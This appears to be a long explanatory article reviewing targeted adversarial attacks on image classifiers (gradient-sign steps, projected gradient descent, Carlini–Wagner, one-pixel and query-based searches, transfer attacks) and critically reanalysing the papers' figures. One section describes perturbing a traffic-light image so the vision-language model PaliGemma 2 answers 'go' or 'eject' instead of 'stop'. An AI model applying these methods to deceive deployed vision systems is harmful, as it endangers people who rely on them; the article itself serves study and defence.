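*Neural networks are magical*, an article in the online programming journal Codewords, gives a target label chosen beforehand and its baseline probability, both of which the panda figure lacks. GoogLeNet initially gave a plain black square 27% for "velvet" and 4% for "paper towel". One step along the gradient for "paper towel", with every change smaller than 1/256, raised that label to 16%. This is a fourfold increase, a gain of 12 percentage points, and a rise of about 1.5 in log-odds.

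In an appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues fed images of random noise to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, changing each image by one gradient step towards a chosen label. They counted a success when the network gave that label a probability of at least 50%. The success rate averaged 75.3% over the ten labels. It was 100% for "frog" and "truck" and 24.7% for "airplane".

The 100% score for "truck" is more impressive than the one for "frog". Even without the step, the network gave some label more than 50% on 93.4% of the noise pictures. About half of those labels were "frog" and none were "truck", so the success rate before the step was roughly 46% for "frog" and zero for "truck". Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that the method might do worse with more labels, because it could accidentally raise the probability of the wrong one. Carlini and Wagner's later ImageNet test supported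 this, as a single step reached a random target only 2% of the time.

### Why many tiny changes add up

How can changes of 0.007 overturn a confident label? Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear classifier, in which each logit is just a weighted sum of the colour values, w · x. Adding a change η to the picture adds w · η to the logit. If every element of η has size ε and the same sign as its weight, no two contributions cancel, and the logit grows by

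$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|) = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of colour values. The largest change to any value stays at ε however big the picture is, but the effect on the logit grows in proportion to n.

If a colour picture has 150,528 values and every weight has size 0.01, changing each value by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 10.5 to the logit. This multiplies the odds by about 36,000 if the other logits don't change. If the changes have random signs instead, most of their effects cancel, and the typical net effect is about 0.027, smaller by a factor of 388 (the square root of the number of values). This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues' random noise had so little effect.

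Andrej Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, condenses the argument into an example small enough to check by hand. The "picture" has ten numbers, and the classifier has ten weights, each either 1 or −1:

| Position | Weight | Original value | Altered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
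| 6 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1 | −4 | −3.5 |
| 9 | −1 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Score (sum of weight times value) | | −3 | 2 |
| Probability of label 1 | | 4.7% | 88% |

Karpathy moved each of the ten inputs by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign. Each move added 0.5 to the score, for a total rise of 5. The score here is also the log-odds, so the probability rose from 4.7% to 88%, nearly 19 times its starting value. A change of 0.5 is noticeable in inputs of this size, but with 12,288 inputs and weights of the same size, changing each input by 0.0004 would have the same effect.

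Karpathy used that number of inputs in his real experiment, which trained a linear classifier on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A linear classifier needs no search, because the gradient of a label's score is that label's weights. To get a picture labeled "goldfish", he added a fraction of the goldfish weights to it. The classifier was right only 3% of the time, so its wrong labels are weak evidence about good classifiers, as he concedes. Comparing versions of the classifier is more useful. One version with large, noisy weights gave the wrong label a probability of 100% after virtually invisible changes to the pictures. Versions trained to keep their weights small and smooth needed visible changes, as the formula predicts, but one of them was right only 1.6% of the time.

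Real networks aren't linear, and the main dispute was whether they are linear enough. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every picture, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues responded by moving an image of a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction and plotting the ten logits. The logits followed straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide stretch of the line rather than appearing in isolated pockets.

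When each pixel value was changed by 0.25, which is plainly visible on a digit, the error rate of a linear classifier separating 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, which is more complex, mislabelled 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. An RBF network, a strongly non-linear type of classifier, mislabelled 55.4%, but its confidence in those mistakes averaged only 1.2%.

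*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption behind this explanation. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at kinks, and the paper counted the pieces along the line from a picture to its altered version. If the linear explanation held strictly, both pictures would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and a line in the gradient-sign direction crossed considerably more kinks than one in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation.

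That seems right for the strict version of the claim, but a line can cross many kinks without bending much overall. The argument that small changes add up needs only the nearly straight rise in the target label's logit that Carlini and Wagner measured. The linear approximation fails more seriously when the target label is far away, and the remedy is to recalculate the gradient along the way.

### Many small steps instead of one

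After each small step, the attacker computes a new gradient at the altered picture and steps again:

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\Big(x_i - \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x_i, t)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the picture onto the nearest one within the perturbation budget. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) describes this method, projected gradient descent, as a multi-step version of the gradient-sign method.

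When the budget limits the largest change to any value, projection clips each value to the allowed range. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, the budget is 16 and each step is 2. Eight steps in the same direction take the value to 116. A ninth would take it to 118, so the projection returns it to 116. The value can also move back if the gradient later changes sign, which is not possible with a single step. If a third label's probability starts to overtake the others, that label gets more weight in the next gradient, and the next step pushes its probability down.

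A single gradient-sign step had almost never reached a chosen label on Inception v3. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the step, recalculating the gradient each time, the attack reached 99% of random targets and 98% of the least likely ones. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.01 and 0.03, respectively. Recalculating the gradient could not have helped this much if the network had been close to linear over the whole distance.

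In the Codewords article, the classifier's label for an image of a panda changed to "vulture" over 100 steps, passing through "ostrich" on the way. The label for a photograph of a dog never became "tennis ball" and only changed from one kind of dog to another. Jeff Dean, who worked on neural networks at Google, suggested to the article's author that the network had been trained on so many dogs that it recognized them better than pandas.

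DeepFool, another method from this period, makes more direct use of the linear approximation. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear, calculates the nearest point at which the label would change, moves towards it, and repeats because the network is not in fact linear. It is untargeted, but the same geometry works for a chosen label. Let o be the original label and t the target label. In a linear classifier, the smallest Euclidean change that brings their logits level is

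$$r = \frac{z_o - z_t}{\lVert w_t - w_o\rVert_2^2}\,(w_t - w_o)$$

An untargeted method computes the change r needed for each wrong label to catch up with the original label o, then uses the shortest one. A targeted version computes r only for the target label t. If t's score trails o's by 4 and w_t − w_o has length 2, then r has length 4/2 = 2. With more than two labels, a third may still be ahead at that point, so a targeted version has to check for this and continue if necessary.

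### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to Szegedy and colleagues' aim of finding the smallest change, and asked which loss works best. Their attack minimises

$$\text{distance}(x, x+\delta) + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where δ is the change and f is a loss that falls to zero or below exactly when the classifier returns the target label. The constant now multiplies the loss rather than the distance, so here the attacker does want the smallest c that works.

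Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, the part of the loss that pushes the picture towards the target label, on MNIST. One version took the highest probability among the other labels and subtracted the target label's probability. With their preferred way of keeping colour values valid, it reached 44% of random targets, and 18% when they counted only the hardest target for each picture. The same formula with logits in place of probabilities reached 100% in both cases. Probabilities work badly here because the S-curve is flat at the start. For a loss that depended on probability, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original picture and about one half at the altered one. If c, the weight on f, is large enough to start changing the picture, it is therefore soon far too large, and the search moves towards the target without regard to the size of the change. Cross-entropy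 succeeded every time but needed larger changes than the logit version.

The final loss, with a confidence setting k (written κ in the paper), is

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -k\Big)$$

The inner expression is the target margin with its sign reversed. While the target trails, f is positive, and minimising it closes the gap. Once the target leads by k, f stays at −k, so the search can improve the result only by making the change smaller.

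The setting translates directly into a ratio of probabilities, because that ratio depends only on the difference between the two logits:

$$\frac{p_t}{p_{\text{runner-up}}} = e^{\,z_t - z_{\text{runner-up}}} \ge e^{k}$$

With k = 5, the target label is at least e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable as the runner-up. Its own probability is then at least 99.3% if only one other label has a meaningful probability, but could be as low as 13% if all 999 other ImageNet labels were tied for second place. Carlini and Wagner used k = 0 for their main results, which only requires the target to match the runner-up. Their success rate of 100% therefore doesn't show whether a typical picture got 51% or 99% for its new label.

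The DeepFool example shows how the choice of c affects the result. The target trails by 4, and each unit of distance d closes the gap by 2, so the attacker minimises d² + c · max(4 − 2d, 0). At c = 1, the minimum is at d = 1, where the target still trails by 2. At c = 2, it is at d = 2, which just closes the gap. A larger c gives the same answer in this linear case. In a real network it tends to produce a larger change than necessary, so Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search for a small value that worked, each with up to 10,000 gradient steps. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, and values above 1 always succeeded but gave larger changes.

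They also avoided clipping colour values, because a clipped value can get stuck once it has passed the limit, where a slight change to it doesn't affect the loss. Instead, they wrote each value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and had the search adjust w.

To measure how much the choice of target matters, they targeted every wrong label for each picture and recorded the easiest, the hardest and a random one.

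| Carlini and Wagner | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: Euclidean distance | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10: largest change to a value | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| MNIST: Euclidean distance | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10: success of the one-step method | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10: success of the repeated-step method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The distances come from their own attack, which succeeded on every picture and every target. On CIFAR-10, the hardest label took three times as much change as the easiest. Part of that gap may be artificial, because their CIFAR-10 network was right only 80% of the time, and a picture the network already misclassifies needs no change to reach its easiest target. Even the hardest targets required changes of only about five steps out of 255. On MNIST the changes were larger and sometimes visible, especially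 when the attack turned a 7 into a 6.

For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner say that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to reach any desired label. This overstates their result a little, since their average largest change for a random target was 0.006, or one and a half steps, so some pictures must have needed more than one. Their 1,000 ImageNet photographs almost certainly included dozens of dogs, and the attack produced the chosen label for all of them. The attempt to get a dog classified as a tennis ball probably failed more because the method was simple than because the dog had any special protection, though the two experiments used different networks.

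### Defensive distillation

When Carlini and Wagner published this attack in 2016, defensive distillation was one of the most promising defences. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In this method, engineers train one network, record the probabilities it assigns to the training pictures (for example, 80% for "7" and 20% for "1"), and train a second network of the same design to reproduce them. They divide the logits by a constant T during training, but not when they put the second network into use. The inventors hoped that these softer training targets would keep the network from fitting its training pictures too closely, and so remove the blind spots.

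The procedure mainly inflated the logits, because the second network has to make up for the division by T during training. If T is 100 and the divided logits of two labels differ by 10, the undivided logits differ by 1,000, and the less likely label's probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the other's. The usual 32-bit number format cannot represent a number that small, so the computer stores zero, and often does the same with the gradient that older attacks followed.

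The labels were no harder to reach, though. The Carlini–Wagner loss uses the logits before softmax, where a gap of 1,000 is as easy to measure as a gap of 10. A simpler fix is to divide the logits by T again when computing the attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016) had already tried this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, along with two other small changes to an older attack. They reached the target label on 96.4% of MNIST digits by changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels, or about 37 of 784.

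The older attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, so raising T appeared to strengthen the defence. But with their new attack, Carlini and Wagner found no relation between T and the size of the change required (a correlation of −0.05).

They concluded that distillation adds almost no value, though their CIFAR-10 results suggest slightly more benefit. The average Euclidean distance to a random target rose from 0.33 to 0.60, so the attacker had to change the picture nearly twice as much. Still, the changes remained small, and all of these attacks succeeded. The one-step gradient-sign method, however, kept failing on distilled networks even with the logits divided by T, and they could not explain why.

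They used the confidence setting, k, for a second attack that did not use the distilled network's gradients. They computed altered digits on an ordinary network with a high k, then ran the distilled network on them. At k = 40, nearly all the altered digits fooled it.

### Training on altered pictures

Adversarial training resists these attacks better because it changes how the network classifies altered pictures instead of hiding the gradient. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early version, half of the training loss came from ordinary digits and half from digits altered by a gradient-sign step, which was recalculated as the network changed. This training cut their maxout network's error rate on digits altered in this way from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size made little difference (the error rates were 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise), so the network had to be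 trained on changes in the harmful direction.

In this case the defence improved accuracy on unaltered digits, with the error rate falling from 1.14% to 0.78% for a network of the same size. But the defended network was still confident when it was wrong, giving the wrong label an average probability of 81.4%, so its probabilities were little help in spotting errors.

The 17.9% error rate comes from a single untargeted step, the same kind of alteration the network was trained on. The history of distillation is a good reason not to treat such a figure as final. A network can learn to resist one step and still be fooled by many, so later forms of adversarial training use repeated steps. The error rate from any particular attack is only a lower limit on what a better attack could achieve within the same budget.

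A robustness figure limits the success of targeted attacks, because any picture given the attacker's chosen wrong label has been misclassified. If 70% of pictures keep their correct label under every change the budget allows, no attacker within that budget can move more than 30% of them to a chosen wrong label. But experimenters can rarely check every allowed change, and they usually report the result of the strongest attack they tried. For present-day classifiers too, we can't judge how well a defence works from a percentage without knowing the budget and the attack. We also can't judge how a hardened ImageNet classifier fares in 2026 from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 results on digits.

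### From labels to answer words

The gradient method also works on models that answer questions about pictures. In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrated this on PaliGemma 2, an openly available Google model that takes a picture and text as input and writes a reply. Given an unaltered picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", the model replied "stop".

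PaliGemma 2 computes a logit for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, rather than for a fixed list of picture labels. In the setting NVIDIA used, it returns the one with the highest logit. The target label is therefore the word "go", and the loss is the logit of "stop" minus the logit of "go". This is the Carlini–Wagner loss with a single rival and no limit k. NVIDIA's engineers followed its gradient with projected gradient descent for 20 steps and printed the logits along the way. The last column is calculated from these logits.

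| Step | Logit of "stop" | Logit of "go" | "Go" minus "stop" | Probability of "go" divided by that of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | −1.3 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 | +4.2 | 66 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 | +6.6 | 730 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 13.8 | +7.8 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 | +8.1 | 3,400 |

By step 8, "go" was well ahead of "stop", the original answer. Between steps 4 and 20, the difference between their logits moved by 9.4 in favour of "go". The logit of "go" rose by only 1.9 while that of "stop" fell by 7.6, so about four-fifths of the gain came from suppressing "stop". The ratio in the last column isn't a relative gain, because the first reading was taken after four steps had already changed the picture, and because the probability of "go" also depends on the logits of all the other words.

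The loss compares only two words, so in principle a third could have become more likely than both, but the model answered "go". NVIDIA's engineers then ran the same procedure for "eject", another word in the model's vocabulary but not a sensible answer to the question, and the model answered "eject". Developers who build a system around "stop" and "go" may not have planned for other answers.

This demonstration used one picture, one question and full access to an ordinary public version of the model, so it gives no success rate and does not test any defence. It does show that the 2013 procedure needs very little adapting for a model of this kind. An attacker only has to replace the label's logit with the logit of a word.

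## Changing a few pixels by trial and error

An attacker who can't calculate gradients can still try random changes, read the probabilities the classifier returns, and keep the changes that help. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes only one pixel per picture this way. It sets no limit on how far the pixel's colour can move, so the perturbation budget is one pixel. The results changed between versions of the paper, and the figures here come from the seventh, dated October 2019.

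### Differential evolution

A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, and each can take 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes, too many to test one by one. Su and colleagues therefore used differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate changes and combines them to make new ones.

Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. Changing three pixels takes a list of 15 numbers, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The search starts with 400 candidates. Their positions are random, and their colour values come from a bell curve centred on 128, the middle of the range.

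In every round, each of the 400 candidates gets one rival, called its child. To make a child, the computer picks three candidates a, b and c at random and calculates

$$\text{child} = a + 0.5\,(b - c)$$

for each of the five numbers. For example:

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 12 | 200 | 50 | 30 |
| b | 20 | 8 | 100 | 90 | 250 |
| c | 14 | 10 | 140 | 50 | 150 |
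| Child | 13 | 11 | 180 | 70 | 80 |

Early on, the candidates lie scattered across the picture, so b and c differ a lot and the child lands far from a. Later, when many candidates have gathered around a promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search makes fine adjustments. (The paper prints a plus sign between b and c. This must be a misprint, because adding them would give the child in the example a red value of 320, beyond the maximum of 255.)

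The classifier then scores the picture with each child's change applied. A child replaces its parent only if its change gives the target label a higher probability than the parent's did. Because a child can replace only its own parent, one very good candidate can't quickly displace all the others, and the search keeps exploring several parts of the picture. It stops after 100 rounds, or as soon as the target label's probability passes 50%.

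The probability is therefore both the search signal and the result. The selection step only checks which of two probabilities is higher, and comparing log-odds would always select the same candidate. This is why the flat start of the S-curve, which ruined one of Carlini and Wagner's loss functions, isn't a problem here. But the interface has to return enough decimals, because the search can't choose between a parent and a child whose probabilities both appear as 0.0000.

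On the three CIFAR-10 networks that Su and colleagues tested, the search evaluated an average of 12,400 to 20,000 altered pictures, roughly one in a million of the possible changes.

### One, three and five pixels on CIFAR-10

The three networks were all convolutional: AllConv, Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. For each network, Su and colleagues drew 500 pictures from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set on the data science competition site Kaggle. They tried to make the network assign each of the nine wrong labels to every picture. Some of the Kaggle pictures are blurred, rotated or already contain stray bad pixels. A smaller experiment used the original CIFAR-10 pictures.

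| Su and colleagues, one pixel | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle: targeted success rate | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Kaggle: pictures moved to at least one wrong label | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle: "confidence" | 79.40% | 75.02% | 65.25% |
| Original: targeted success rate | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |
| Original: pictures moved to at least one wrong label | 22.67% | 32.00% | 30.33% |
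| Original: "confidence" | 54.10% | 54.20% | 49.34% |

The paper's best-known result, that changing one pixel is enough for 68.36% of pictures, is the average of the second row. A picture counts as a success if any of the nine attempts worked, so an attacker who needs one particular label succeeds less often, about one time in five.

Su and colleagues report that the three networks could be made to give a picture an average of 1.9, 2.3 and 1.7 different wrong labels. Multiplying the targeted success rate by the nine possible wrong labels gives slightly lower averages of 1.8, 2.1 and 1.5. Among pictures that could be given at least one wrong label, the average was between 2.4 and 2.9. In the most extreme case, AllConv gave a picture of a dog any of the nine other labels, each with a probability near 100%, depending on which pixel was changed and to what colour.

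With three pixels, the targeted success rate on AllConv doubled to 40.57%, and 86.53% of pictures could be changed to get at least one wrong label. With five pixels, the rates were 44.00% and 86.34%. The small difference between three and five pixels is hard to interpret because Su and colleagues attribute the five-pixel result to NiN in a table caption but to AllConv in the text. They also scored the same number of pictures in both experiments, although the search has to find 25 numbers for five pixels and only 15 for three.

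The label changes that were easy to cause were mostly the ones a person would guess. A cat could readily be relabeled as a dog, but hardly ever as an automobile. If one label was easy to reach from another, the reverse was usually easy too, but there were exceptions. On NiN, pictures of ships were easily moved to other labels, but other pictures were rarely labeled as ships. On the original CIFAR-10 pictures, ships were often labeled as airplanes, but airplanes were seldom labeled as ships. The exceptions in the Kaggle experiment differed between networks, so an attacker could not count on them without testing the specific network.

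### What the paper means by confidence

Su and colleagues calculated the 79.40% "confidence" on AllConv by adding up the target label's probability over the successful attempts and dividing by the number of successes. Dividing the same total by the number of all attempts would give 15.7%. The paper describes confidence as this smaller average divided by the success rate.

Failed attempts also leave the target label with some probability, so neither number is the mean over all attempts. Su and colleagues don't report those probabilities, but a label that isn't the classifier's top prediction can have at most 50%. The mean on AllConv is therefore between 15.7% and about 56%.

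An average over successes alone can also fall when an attack improves. On AllConv, changing three pixels instead of one doubled the success rate, but average confidence fell from 79.40% to 79.17%, probably because the successes now included harder images. Multiplying confidence by the success rate gives 15.7% for one pixel and 32.1% for three, which describes the effect of the two extra pixels much better. The search also stopped once the target label passed 50%, so 79% is not the highest probability that one pixel could have produced.

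The paper gives no baseline probabilities, so we can't calculate a relative gain. But the baseline averaged at most 10% on the Kaggle pictures, because the attack targeted all nine labels that the network had not chosen for each picture, and those nine had a combined probability of at most 90%.

### How much of this is the search, and how much the pictures

As a control, Su and colleagues changed one random pixel to a random colour, 100 times per picture, and checked whether any of these changes altered the label. On AllConv, at least one change did so for 49.70% of the Kaggle pictures, compared with 68.71% for differential evolution. The random changes worked for 41.72% of pictures on NiN and 15.57% on VGG16. Random changes were therefore enough for much of the untargeted success on AllConv and NiN. The paper states that both methods scored 80,000 pictures, which is hard to reconcile with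 100 tries per picture. The control is untargeted, so it doesn't show how often random changes would have produced a chosen label.

The lower half of the results table suggests that many Kaggle pictures were close to changing label before the attack. On the original pictures, the targeted success rate fell by a factor of 3 to 6. Su and colleagues attribute this to cleaner pictures, on which the networks are more accurate and confident. They also used only pictures that the network had labelled correctly, as did the follow-up *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019).

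But they also weakened the search, to 300 candidates and 50 rounds, reasoning that on Kaggle pictures it had always succeeded early. Their averages for those pictures work out to 31 to 50 rounds of 400 candidates, so the shorter search probably missed some successes. The experiment can't separate the effect of the weaker search from that of the other change.

Su and colleagues also argue that one-pixel changes weaken Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, in which many tiny changes add up. But the change to the chosen pixel was large, averaging 100 to 115 out of 255 in each colour. In a linear classifier whose 3,072 weights all had the same size, changing three values by 100 would have the same effect as changing every value by only about a tenth of one step on the same scale. So either some pixels have far more influence than the average, or the picture was already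 almost at the boundary between labels. A large change to one pixel and a tiny change to every pixel may need different explanations.

Later search methods have not settled how often changing one pixel can fool a classifier. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists success rates of 42–71% for differential evolution on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 26–50% for CMA-ES, a related method, on traffic signs and handwritten digits. Su and colleagues had suggested CMA-ES as a possible improvement, but these rates can't show which method is better because they come from different images. The range for differential evolution is also far above the 17–23% that Su and colleagues measured for a chosen label, so it doesn't indicate how often targeted attacks succeed.

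### The ImageNet test had no target label

Su and colleagues' ImageNet experiment was untargeted. They resized 600 photographs to 227 by 227 pixels and searched each for the one-pixel change that most reduced the correct label's probability on a version of AlexNet. According to the abstract, 16.04% of the photographs changed label, and their new labels had an average probability of 22.91%.

An average of 22.91% is 229 times the 0.1% each label would get if the probability were split equally. It is still low for a top-ranked label, because the search didn't try to raise the probability of any particular label. It had no control over which labels gained the probability that the correct label lost. The experiment didn't measure how often changing one pixel could produce "teapot", or any other label chosen in advance.

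The body of the paper still contains a success rate of 41.23% and a label probability of 5.53% from an earlier version. AlexNet mislabelled 42.74% of unaltered pictures, so an attack that changed nothing would roughly match that success rate if those pictures counted as successes. A label with 5.53% has 55 times an equal share, and as few as 19 labels could hold all the probability, so the 5.53% doesn't support Su and colleagues' interpretation that one pixel can make the probabilities nearly uniform.

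### Driving a black square to any label

Reaching a chosen label out of 1,000 takes more pixels, at least from a blank start. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) report that an earlier attempt, which used differential evolution to change a few pixels on a blank canvas, worked on small collections but failed on ImageNet. Their method, SPOOF, is simpler and has no population. It starts from a black square, picks a random pixel and one of its three colour values, and replaces that value with a random one. The computer keeps the change if the target label's probability goes up, and otherwise undoes it and tries another.

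Gupta and colleagues ran this for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels and repeated the whole experiment five times. Each run used 50,000 queries per label, where a query is one picture submitted and scored. The finished pictures look like coloured specks on black.

| SPOOF after 50,000 queries | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels reached | 89.12% | 96.04% | 100% |
| Median final probability | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |
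| Mean final probability | 75.42% | 79.53% | 99.41% |
| Pixels changed (median) | 2.35% | 1.25% | 3.62% |

ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, reached a median of 95% after 13,700 queries. AlexNet and ResNet-50 took substantially longer, but Gupta and colleagues plot the two networks' progress without stating when they reached 95%. The gap between median and mean shows that the search made little progress on a minority of labels for both of these convolutional networks.

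The paper doesn't report the target labels' mean starting probability, but it is exactly 0.1% on any classifier, because every search began with the same black square and each of the 1,000 labels was the target once. SPOOF raised the mean by 75.3 percentage points on AlexNet, 79.4 on ResNet-50 and 99.3 on ViT-B/16. Individual labels probably started at very different levels, since GoogLeNet assigned 27% to "velvet" on a black square.

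The comparison includes only one transformer, so it can't show that transformers are easier to fool in general. Which of the two convolutional networks is easier to fool also depends on the method. Gupta and colleagues repeated a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, which evolved whole pictures of coloured noise towards a target label. With 50,000 queries per label, the median reached 99.91% on AlexNet and 79.51% on ResNet-50. With SPOOF, ResNet-50 gave the higher median.

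The same rerun shows that a small query budget can easily make a classifier look robust. With about 8,000 queries per label, as in the original experiment, AlexNet's median was 25.89%. Nguyen and colleagues had obtained 21.59% and found this kind of picture hard to evolve. With six times as many queries, AlexNet's median rose to almost 100%.

SPOOF still fooled the classifiers after they were trained to recognise such pictures. Gupta and colleagues added a 1,001st label for fooling pictures and retrained the last layer of each network on 10,000 examples. SPOOF then reached medians of 97.24%, 99.72% and 99.99%, but it used 150,000 queries per label instead of 50,000, so these figures don't show how much retraining would have helped at 50,000. Retraining did protect ResNet-50 against the evolved noise, lowering the median from 79.51% to 2.60%. Retraining more than the last layer might have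 worked better.

The starting canvas mattered as well. SPOOF worked best from black, somewhat more slowly from white and worst from random pixels.

### Nearly blank pictures and random dots

*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) applied almost the same search to image encoders. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and image search systems compare embeddings to match pictures with captions or other pictures. The score is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Because this score is not a probability, increases in it are not gains in label probability.

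The search started from a white canvas and tried 50,000 changes per target, keeping each one that raised the image's similarity to the target. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the targets were phrases such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel", one for each ImageNet label. The mean similarity rose from 0.176 for the blank canvas to 0.331, compared with 0.267 for real photographs that matched the phrase. In 94.1% of cases, the target phrase ranked first among the 1,000. This figure is comparable to a targeted success rate, because a CLIP classifier also picks the label whose phrase ranks first. The changes affected about 440 of the 150,528 colour values, or 0.29%.

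DINOv3, an encoder trained on pictures without captions, was nearly as easy to steer. The target for each label was the average embedding of real photographs with that label, and the intended target ranked first in 85.8% of cases.

As a control, Gupta and colleagues made a second picture for every target with the same number of changed values, but chose the places and values at random. The target then ranked first in 0.1% of cases on both encoders, and its median rank was 504 on OpenCLIP and 509 on DINOv3. A few hundred coloured dots on white are therefore not enough by themselves to make the target rank first, and neither is matching the number of dots to the target.

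The ranks are weaker evidence than the similarities. Exactly one of the 1,000 targets ranks first for any picture, so pictures made without regard to the target must rank it first about 0.1% of the time on average, however the encoder responds to dots. On OpenCLIP, random dots lowered the mean similarity to the target from 0.176 to 0.138, so the rise to 0.331 with optimised dots can't be a general effect of disturbing the canvas. On DINOv3, random dots raised the mean similarity slightly, from −0.036 to −0.020, while optimised dots raised it to 0.537.

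The control also tests only one random picture per target, while the search had 50,000 attempts. Scoring 50,000 random pictures and keeping the best would show how much of the search's result comes from building on earlier changes and how much from the number of attempts.

On OpenCLIP, the target ranked first in 94.1% of cases when the starting canvas was white, 35.3% when it was black and 0.1% when it was random pixels. SPOOF did better from black than from white, so neither colour is best in general. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a plain background helps because the dots then supply nearly all the picture's content, whereas they get lost on a noisy one.

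The result is also fragile. In a sample of 64 targets, saving the OpenCLIP pictures as JPEG files at quality 75 cut the share of targets ranked first from 93.8% to 14.1%, and cropping the pictures to their central 90% cut it to 4.7%. A version of OpenCLIP that divides the picture into larger patches ranked the target first in 1.1% of cases. An attacker would have to know which encoder a system uses and get the picture to it unchanged.

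## Making a targeted image work on a model the attacker has not seen

The dotted pictures that steered one version of OpenCLIP almost never worked on a version with larger patches. Photographs altered by gradient steps also transfer poorly between models, but mainly when the attacker needs one particular label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) were the first to measure this on ImageNet, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They used five convolutional networks: ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They drew 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly and, for each, chose by hand a target label far in meaning from the original. No network gave any unaltered photograph its target label, so the baseline targeted success rate was zero.

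One experiment altered each of 100 photographs in 100 gradient steps on one network, the surrogate, then tested the altered versions on four other networks. The surrogate returned the target label for all 100 photographs. The other networks returned it for between 0 and 4 of them, and fewer than 2 on average. When the same approach aimed for any wrong label instead of a target label, the other networks mislabelled between 61% and 95% of the altered photographs.

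Larger changes didn't help. Liu and colleagues measured the size of a change by its root mean square on the scale from 0 to 255, which can't exceed 16 under the 16/255 budget of later work. Raising it from about 23 to about 31 still left the average below 2 in 100. When they added random noise of size 23.6 to the photographs as a control, the networks still labelled 67% to 86% of them correctly. Noise never produced the target label.

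They offer a geometric explanation for the gap between targeted and untargeted transfer. The gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, so a small change in the best direction for one network has very little effect on another. But in the example they plotted, a photograph of an anemone fish, the regions in which the networks kept the original label had similar outlines. An untargeted change only has to leave that region, while a targeted one has to reach the region of one particular label. In a flat slice through the space of pictures, spanned by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction, each network returned between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 labels, so most target labels did not appear there.

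### Computing one picture on several networks

Liu and colleagues reasoned that a picture that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another. They therefore replaced the target label's probability on one surrogate with its weighted average over k surrogates:

$$\text{minimise } -\ln\big(\alpha_1 p_t^{(1)} + \dots + \alpha_k p_t^{(k)}\big) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

Here p_t^(i) is the target label's probability on surrogate i, the weights α sum to 1, and d is the distance between the original picture x and the altered picture x′. They gave four surrogate networks equal weights and used the fifth as the victim. They also set λ to zero, so only the size and number of steps limited the change.

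| Liu and colleagues: victim model | Best single surrogate | Four surrogates | Four surrogates, target in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% | 87% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 88% |
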